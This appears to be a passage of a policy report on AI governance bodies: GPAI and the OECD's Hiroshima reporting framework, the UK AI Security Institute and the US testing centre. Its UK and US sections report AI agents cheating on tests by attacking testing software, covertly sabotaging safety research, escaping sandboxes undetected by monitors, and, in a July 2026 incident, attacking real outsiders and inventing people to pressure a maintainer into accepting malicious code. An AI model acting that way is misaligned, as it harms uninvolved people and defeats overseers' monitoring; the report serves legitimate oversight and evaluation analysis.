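- expanding the OECD's database of AI policies and adding live data on computing capacity and investment;
- getting more organisations to use the Hiroshima reporting framework, and making it easier to use;
- analysing new developments, including AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence;
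- adding open-source tools to a catalogue of ways to test and improve AI systems;
- writing a policy toolkit for governments, including those outside GPAI;
- studying AI's effects on agriculture and other priority sectors.

Several of these could save a small ministry a lot of work. An official drafting a rule on AI in hiring, for instance, could look up what other countries had tried. But they largely continue OECD work, so it is hard to separate GPAI's contribution from what the OECD would have done anyway. Ministers praised GPAI for building "important bridges" between research and policy, but the summary gives no example of a law or government decision that changed as a result.

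The three expert centres have moved further towards practical work. The Paris centre is part of Inria, France's national computer science institute, and the Tokyo centre belongs to NICT, Japan's communications research institute. Staff at the Montreal centre, CEIMIA, co-wrote both the detection report and the 2022 recommender report. The OECD now describes the centres' role as helping to test, pilot and scale up projects. In New Delhi the centres reported on pilots, competitions and activities for young people, but the co-chairs' summary includes no results from the pilots.

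### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The most visible item in the current programme came from outside GPAI. In May 2023 the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. It led to a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for companies that develop advanced AI, such as assessing risks, reporting publicly on their systems and helping people identify AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains. The OECD opened the resulting framework in February 2025.

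The G7 created the code, and the OECD runs the reporting system. The same OECD secretariat supports GPAI, whose Council has made improving the system one of its priorities. GPAI membership also helps determine who can take part. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an organisation must be based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI. Infosys, for example, is based in India, which belongs to GPAI but not the OECD. Companies based in China do not qualify.

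The first version had 39 questions in seven areas:

1. How the organisation identifies and evaluates risks.
2. How it manages those risks and protects its systems.
3. What it tells the public about its advanced AI systems.
4. Who is responsible for AI inside the organisation, and how it handles incidents.
5. How it helps people recognise AI-generated content.
6. What research on safety it carries out or pays for.
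7. How it tries to make AI benefit society.

Respondents could describe a single model, the whole company or a mixture, at any length. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* put the time needed at about three to four hours, which is not much for a large developer with several models and safety teams. The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, with a simpler format, separate questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them, and coverage of AI agents.

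Participation has grown, with the OECD publishing 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026 up to 19 November. Sixteen organisations reported in both years, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Ten of the newcomers were from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had no reports on the list in 2025. The total is a poor measure of how much of the frontier AI industry takes part, because the reporting organisations also include the Paris public transport operator and a preparatory school in South Korea.

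More than 50 organisations had pledged to report by the launch of version 2.0, according to the OECD (2026), but fewer than half of them had a 2026 report on the list by 19 November. Amazon, which had reported in 2025, and the French model developer Mistral AI were among those without one. They may still submit one, since the OECD accepts reports throughout the year.

The OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports before publication, and that permission to use the framework's brand does not certify compliance with the code. It would therefore publish a company's description of an excellent testing programme unchanged, even if the company rarely used the programme.

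Bogen and colleagues, writing for Brookings, examined the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and most were too general to verify. Many organisations did not distinguish their current practices from planned ones. They rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether their safeguards worked. Some leading model developers, the companies best able to give details, mostly referred readers to their own published policies instead. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework submitted a report.

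Companies told the OECD that writing reports under the framework made their technical, legal and management teams talk to one another and clarify who was responsible for what. Customers can also use the reports to ask suppliers better questions. But the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* says participants strongly objected to being ranked because they thought rankings would penalise honesty. Their concern is reasonable, since a company that admits to a weakness could score worse than one that hides it. Without a fair comparison, though, a company gains little from having better safeguards than its competitors.

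According to the first reports, most organisations told users when AI was involved, but the OECD found only limited use of watermarks and other technical markers, mostly in trials at larger firms. Two years after the GPAI experts asked for reliable detectors, voluntary action was still far from providing them.

### Little uptake, or influence that is hard to see?

The main criticism of GPAI is that it publishes many reports that few people use and has no authority to change that. In 2024 Brookings judged that the original partnership had produced few useful outputs. The recommender project only partly fits this criticism. It helped bring about a planned pilot, but the experts could not compel a company to run the study. The detection proposal was also unenforceable until the EU passed its own, different rule.

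GPAI's defenders usually argue that this kind of influence works slowly. Legislators need definitions, examples from other countries and people who understand the technology, and GPAI can supply all three without giving orders. The best example is the OECD's definition of an AI system, which the EU and others have used in their laws, though the OECD developed it outside GPAI and before the merger. Its adoption is therefore a good argument for putting GPAI inside an organisation whose work legislators already use, but a much weaker one for the value of what GPAI did in its first four years.

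The expertise is easier to credit to GPAI itself. It brought leading researchers, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, into work on specific policy problems, and governments got their advice cheaply because the experts were unpaid. It is harder to judge whether the merged partnership is good value. The OECD's public description of GPAI gives the dues for new members but no total budget or cost per project. The review by Bogen and colleagues covers only the Hiroshima framework, and the earlier Brookings assessment was written too soon after the merger for the new programme to be judged.

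## The UK AI Security Institute

The OECD publishes companies' accounts of their own safety work without checking them. Checking them takes specialist staff, computing power and access to the models. Britain was the first country to set up a government body to do this, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since created similar bodies, often with British help. Most of them share AISI's main weakness, which is that it has access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

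### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models with £100 million in initial funding, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. The taskforce hired researchers from AI companies and universities, and at the Bletchley Park summit that November the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. By February 2024, the institute had added 23 researchers in about four months and begun testing models before their release.

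AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, when it announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests. It now has over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this recruitment among its main successes because AISI pays less than the private sector.

The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers set its priorities. Being part of government also gives it close contact with the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's defence scientists. In 2024 the institute argued that state testers can judge threats to national security better than private testers can, because they have expertise and information that others lack.

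DSIT gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. That is a cut of about 9% before inflation, followed by three years without an increase. The reduced annual budget is still roughly forty times what GPAI's members paid for their old secretariat.

The government changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few days after Britain declined to sign the Paris summit statement. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also got a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office.

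AISI's work changed less than its new name suggests. According to its *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, its tests in 2024 already covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. Since the renaming, it has published more on fraud, crime and AI-generated images of child abuse. But it has also studied whether chatbots mislead voters, how much AI speeds up office work, and why models tend to tell users what they want to hear.

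### How a pre-deployment test works

The institute first chooses which models to evaluate. In its first year it concentrated on those likely to match or beat the best existing systems. It then needs the developer's consent, which usually rests on a standing agreement. AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have each signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government that includes a commitment to work with the institute. Microsoft signed its own agreement in May 2026. Such memoranda record what both sides intend to do, and normally neither side can enforce them in court.

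For capability tests, developers let the institute switch off some of the filters that block dangerous requests in the public versions of their models. Testers may also want a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, but access to this varies. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which it published in July 2026, the institute had the full reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but not that of the company's two earlier models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

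Staff then run tests in four main areas.

The institute uses 96 short tasks to test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Each task tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. The model typically has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. Longer tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. A full attack on it requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours.

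The institute's biology and chemistry tests assess whether a model could help someone misuse science. In October 2026, for instance, the institute reported on whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection than their developers hope.

**Safeguards.** Staff act as attackers and try to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets round a model's refusals on many different requests.

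Some of AISI's loss-of-control tests measure ability, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer or break out of a sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it runs. Others measure inclination. In April 2026 AISI tested whether models would continue sabotaging a safety research project that they had apparently already begun to sabotage. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview did continue, its private reasoning contradicted what it showed the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Anthropic models, and AISI did not know why.

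The results go to officials and to the developer, which can strengthen its safeguards before release. *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists the NCSC and defence science agencies among the bodies that work closely with the testers. The public learns much less. The institute and its American counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and the UK institute has since reported on the cyber abilities of a few named models. It has tested more than 30 models, but only about half a dozen of its blog posts cover tests of a single named model. In December 2025 it published a general report on trends, which the government says in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* "is not intended to make policy recommendations".

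### Inspect, the institute's testing software

The institute runs its tests on Inspect, a software framework it released in April 2024 for anyone to use and modify. A test in Inspect has three parts: a set of tasks, instructions for how the model may attempt them, and a method of scoring. For a hacking test, the task might describe a network and the flag hidden in it. The instructions would give the model a command line inside a sandbox and a limit on how long it can run. The scorer would check whether the model's answer matches the flag. Another AI model can score answers that have no single correct form, such as advice on a laboratory procedure.

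Because the model is separate from the rest of the test, a tester can run the same test on products from several companies, and another institute can repeat it. The UK institute has added dozens of ready-made tests, tools for building sandboxes, and Inspect Scout, which searches the long records that AI agents leave. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, and DSIT calls it "an international reference point".

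Inspect, the institute's testing software, depends less on AI companies' cooperation than anything else the institute has made, because anyone can run it on a public model. Two testers using it on the same tasks can still get different scores if one sets a higher limit on how long the model can work. The institute found in 2026 that raising such limits changed both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress.

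### What the tests have found

The institute's most useful recent result for policy is probably its estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, but anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. The lag gives defenders time to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without restrictions.

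*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that performed about as well. AISI used 70 of the short tasks so that it could compare the scores with earlier results. Of these tasks, 18 needed only a general technical background and eight needed more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task and ten runs at "The Last Ones".

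| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed models on the short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Result on "The Last Ones" | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of one long run (about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | About $46 | About $1.19 |

The institute concluded that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It considered the upper figure less certain because it had far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again.

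A gap in months gives the age of the closed model that an open model has matched, but does not measure how far the open model trails the best available model in ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had recorded. GLM-5.2, which appeared two months later, matched models from before those jumps. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jump as quickly.

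Those jumps also made the institute's tests less useful. The institute tracks the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling about every eight months, and later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends and nearly exhausted the test suite, and a newer version of Mythos completed all of the simulated attacks. Once a model passes every test, the results show only the model's minimum ability, so the institute has to build harder tests.

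The institute's results on safeguards are mixed. The time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, which the government described as a 40-fold improvement, but they still bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested. In February 2026, two months after publishing that figure, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such automation could reduce the expert time needed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also recorded a rise in success on self-replication tests, from 5% to 60%.

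All these numbers are based on the assumption that models complete tasks in the intended way, but models often try to cheat. In July 2026 the institute reported that every model it had checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing software instead of the target. An automated monitor checked the records, but it misses some cases, so its counts are minimums. Asking the models helped little, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Staff read the records by hand before publishing a score, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated their results. But this checking is slow, and a company about to release a model may not want to wait.

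### The July 2026 incident

One episode in the cheating study now looks like a warning. Staff had set up a cyber test incorrectly, so the model could not solve it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. The attempt failed, and the institute tightened its security.

On 28 July, a week after that study appeared, the security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, staff had been comparing an old cyber range with a new one by running seven models 122 times in total. In ten of those runs, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious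 code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of external harm.

The agents had not escaped, since the institute had deliberately given them open internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It had also turned off the developers' cyber filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. The activity began on 25 July and continued for up to three days because the institute was not monitoring the test as it ran. Its general network monitoring eventually caught the activity.

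The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had been too slow to reconsider. After the earlier cheating episode, it had worked on protecting its own systems, but the July agents targeted people who had no connection with it. Human caution and ordinary security practice stopped the worst attempts, though the institute said that several were only narrowly stopped.

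It stopped its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes. By 1 October 2026, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made them, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most testing:

- Staff must now justify internet access for each test, where before it was the default in cyber ranges, and can restrict which parts of the internet an agent reaches.
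- Monitoring follows a test while it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Test designers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task can be solved as intended.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

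A body that asks companies for the least restricted version of a model takes on risks that ordinary users never face, so its containment has to be at least as good as the developer's own. The institute deserves credit for disclosing its failure within a week and in considerable detail. But it investigated its own mistake, and it arranged the outside review it announced, by the non-profit evaluator METR. The two-month pause also meant that a company could have launched a model without the riskiest cyber tests, since the institute can't delay a release.

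### When the model suspects a test

Mythos 5 had often reasoned during the incident that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, which left it unclear how to interpret the agents' actions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the original test as a simulation to find out how far this belief excused its behaviour. The model again frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour to a lesser degree. The researchers advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe it is in a simulation.

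Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, and such suspicion is now very common. On 2 December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its pre-deployment tests. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and chain of thought. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind the report, found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

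The Chinese press article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor learns less from reading a model's reasoning when the model can work out more silently.

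The researchers also told models to break out of a weakly protected sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it attempted an escape, it succeeded undetected 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Undetected escapes therefore made up about one in six of its runs. A model code-named DERWENT, whose developer the institute did not disclose, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts.

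A model can wonder whether it is being tested and then do exactly what it would have done anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results are worthless. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, separates how often a model suspects a test from how much the suspicion changes its behaviour, and criticises Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 for giving almost no estimate of the second. When Anthropic looked inside the model during its own audits, it found signs in 43% of the records that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. This is more informative than counting suspicions, but it doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

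The damage also depends on what a test is for. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time. A failure is less conclusive, because a model that suspects a test might hold back. Tests of inclination suffer most, because if a model declines to sabotage a project when it thinks it is under observation, its refusal is weak evidence of what it would do unobserved. The institute can therefore still use its tests to establish that a model is dangerous, but they are becoming less reliable as evidence of safety, which is what a government most wants to know when deciding whether to worry about a release.

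Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings as well as its words, because some of its awareness of being tested never appears in its written reasoning. With that access, researchers can try to suppress the awareness and check whether the model's behaviour changes. However, the developer has to agree to this, and it is a much bigger request than early use of the model.

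### Testing with the developer's permission

Like most AI safety institutes, the UK institute can't demand a model, delay a release or order a fix. The developer decides when the testers get a model, which parts they see and how long they have. The institute can lose access even when developers are willing to provide it. In autumn 2026, it went 17 days without access to new American models after the White House asked the companies to hold them back.

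Dependence on the companies could also affect what the institute writes, since a developer it embarrasses may make the next model harder to get. There is little sign so far that this has made the institute timid. It has published the failings of Anthropic's models in its own incident, and in September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. But outsiders can't see how the institute chooses which results to publish, so they can't rule out that it has treated some companies more gently.

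The government responds that cooperation works. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the department, told Parliament in March 2026 that close collaboration with industry lets the two sides share information and reduce risks, and that the institute's tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The timing supports him, since the institute was testing unreleased models by February 2024, while the EU's legal duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. Companies have also let the institute turn off their filters, read models' raw reasoning, and attack the internal monitors that the companies use to watch their own models. Legislators in 2023 probably did not know enough to put any of that in a statute. Companies may also be more open with a tester that cannot fine them.

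This is a good argument for having started without a law, but a weaker one against ever passing one. A statute could guarantee a minimum, such as a fixed period of access before release, and leave companies free to offer more. The record also comes almost entirely from companies that wanted the tests. These companies get expert scrutiny at the taxpayer's expense and some credit for accepting it, so the record doesn't show what would happen with a company that expected a bad result. The institute can test open-weight models without a company's cooperation by downloading them after release, but by then no one can recall them.

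Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should prepare to rely less on early access to models. They want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers, with Inspect as the common standard and an official body to certify the firms, and to lead research on problems such as tracing which AI agent did what. This would make the institute useful even to governments and companies that never show it an unreleased model. But the plan would need a wider mandate from ministers, and private testers would have the same trouble getting access unless customers or the law gave developers a reason to grant it.

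Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer terms. In November 2026 the institute still had no power to compel access. The Prime Minister's latest commitment, in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, was to work towards principles and standards, which the institute will help to write, for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and hoped to agree good practice with the industry that could later inform formal technical standards.

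## The US centre for testing AI models

The American counterpart of the UK institute runs similar tests, and it can't compel companies to cooperate either. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. It has had three names in three years: the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, so the latest name doesn't mean the centre studies a new type of system. The centre has kept its testing agreements with the leading American developers throughout. But it has no permanent director, it publishes less than it used to, and security agencies now lead the most sensitive tests.

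### From safety institute to standards centre

The Commerce Department created the institute within NIST in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. NIST suited a body without enforcement powers because companies were used to working with it on voluntary standards. When the department announced the institute's leadership, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said its job was to develop guidelines, engage with civil society and business, and work "in lockstep with our allies". EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, puts the initial budget at $10 million and names Elizabeth Kelly as director from February 2024.

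In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year it used this access to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly with the UK institute. The agreements were voluntary, like the UK institute's memoranda.

The institute's position weakened soon after Trump returned to office. In February 2025 the administration included it in mass firings of recently hired federal staff, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Its employees had not been invited to the Paris summit that month, where Vice President Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

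Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer face such limits (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The complaint fits the institute poorly because it had never had the power to regulate.

The new mission did change the job, though. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, and gives it these tasks among others:

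- agreeing voluntary tests with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of risks to national security;
- helping industry to write guidelines and voluntary standards;
- comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries, and looking for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in the latter;
- representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

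The Commerce Department had already included the last of these in its 2025 statement, where it also told the centre to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. This role is awkward for a testing body because finding that an American model is dangerous gives foreign regulators a reason to restrict it, while the centre is also supposed to resist restrictions it considers unnecessary. The international network of institutes also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

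The evaluations changed less. The centre's mission limits them to "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, all of which the UK institute also tests for. The mission doesn't mention AI systems acting outside human control, but the centre has since published advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to test their models before deployment. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's instructions. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering whether to require clearance for new models before release. The administration had cut the institute's staff in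 2025 but was now relying on its agreements.

### Measuring Chinese models

Much of the centre's published testing concerns Chinese models. It has evaluated several from DeepSeek, and in November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model when it was released. These models are open-weight, so the centre doesn't need the developers' permission to test them.

Its assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, shows how the comparison works. The centre gives models a range of tests and combines the results on one scale, on which 400 points equal a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. If a model solves half of a set of tasks, its odds of success are one to one. A model 400 points higher would have odds of ten to one and solve about 91% of the tasks, and a model 200 points higher would solve about 76%. The scale lets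 the centre plot American and Chinese models on the same chart and read off how many months separate them.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Overall, it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. On cyber tasks, it was similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

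In its summary, NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaking and agent hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. NIST added its usual caveat that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards.

The centre's mission to promote American AI is a reason to suspect bias in these evaluations of America's main competitor, but the capability findings hold up well. The UK institute, which has no such mission, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on its short cyber tasks. A biased tester would have had little reason to report that a Chinese model was only four months behind in hacking.

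The choice of tests matters more. The gap between American and Chinese models was six months on the centre's full set of tests and four on cyber tasks, while the UK institute found almost seven on a long simulated attack. A government could choose among these figures to present China as a close or distant rival. Comparisons of safeguards also need care, because the leading American models are mostly closed, and their developers can filter requests and cut off users. A weak result for an open-weight model may therefore reflect its open release as much as its country of origin.

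### How Executive Order 14409 works

The centre got no named role in the most important American policy on frontier models in 2026. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the text of which is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the defence of computer networks. Section 3 deals with testing and gave officials 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

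1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified benchmarks for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA is the military's electronic intelligence agency, and CISA helps protect civilian networks.
2. The agencies use the benchmarks to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA has the final say, after consulting the heads of CISA and two White House offices.
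3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Developers' participation is voluntary throughout. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models.

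The 30 days are also a maximum. A company that plans to release a model to a group of banks on 1 September could give the government access at the start of August or in the last days of the month, and either would be within the framework. The order doesn't specify what should happen if the model is alarmingly good at hacking. The government could ask the company to wait, but section 3 gives it no power to require a delay.

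The May draft of the order allowed a longer period of up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's view that the shorter period in the signed order was the industry's latest victory against federal oversight. The May draft also had the agencies directly consult the director of NIST, the centre's parent agency. Under the signed order they consult the Commerce secretary, who acts through the director, so NIST is one step further from the process.

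There are good reasons to classify hacking benchmarks. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a published test might give attackers ideas. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the threshold makes sense. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. It also points out that the order has no criteria for trusted partners. Early access to a very capable model is commercially valuable, so firms left out will want to know why.

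The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for the partners. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. But most of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be a better check on technical errors than on political pressure.

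The order is narrower than the centre's own work. The order's benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. The centre can still test for biological and chemical risks under its agreements with companies, but it was now at most an adviser on cyber, the area where models were advancing fastest. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to tell Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter why the order gave the centre no role.

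A White House official said on 3 August, two days after the 60-day deadline, that the details of the administration's voluntary AI safety tests were final. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official didn't explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results, and the government did not publish the framework. Two disclosures in the previous two weeks had made the need for the framework more obvious. OpenAI said that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its models had hacked three companies during cyber tests.

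### Fewer reports and no permanent director

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* presents this as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

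The pause was only partial, as the centre still publishes methods, as well as results for Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out on 17 July, about a month after the reported instruction, and NIST's list of the centre's publications has an item on GLM-5.3, the successor that Z.ai announced in August. The list also includes joint work with the UK institute and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, which is open for comment until February 2027. Reports on American models seem to have been affected most. Americans would learn the most about the products they use from these reports, which companies also have the most reason to dislike.

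The centre's leadership changed quickly. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, but reversed the decision within days. Chris Fall took over and resigned in August after about three months, as The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* reports. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director.

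The centre is also constrained by its budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. This is the same as its first budget in 2024, although it now has agreements with at least five developers and models have become much harder and slower to test. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might want this for public-spirited reasons, but it would also find one competent federal tester more convenient than different demands from every state.

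### Closer to the White House

In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

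Critics worry that this will politicise the centre's findings. If staff conclude that a model from a company close to the president could help someone build a biological weapon, a political adviser might soften or suppress the finding. An adviser might also exaggerate or publicise a finding against a company out of favour. An informal arrangement makes such interference harder to detect, because there may be no written record of who asked for a change.

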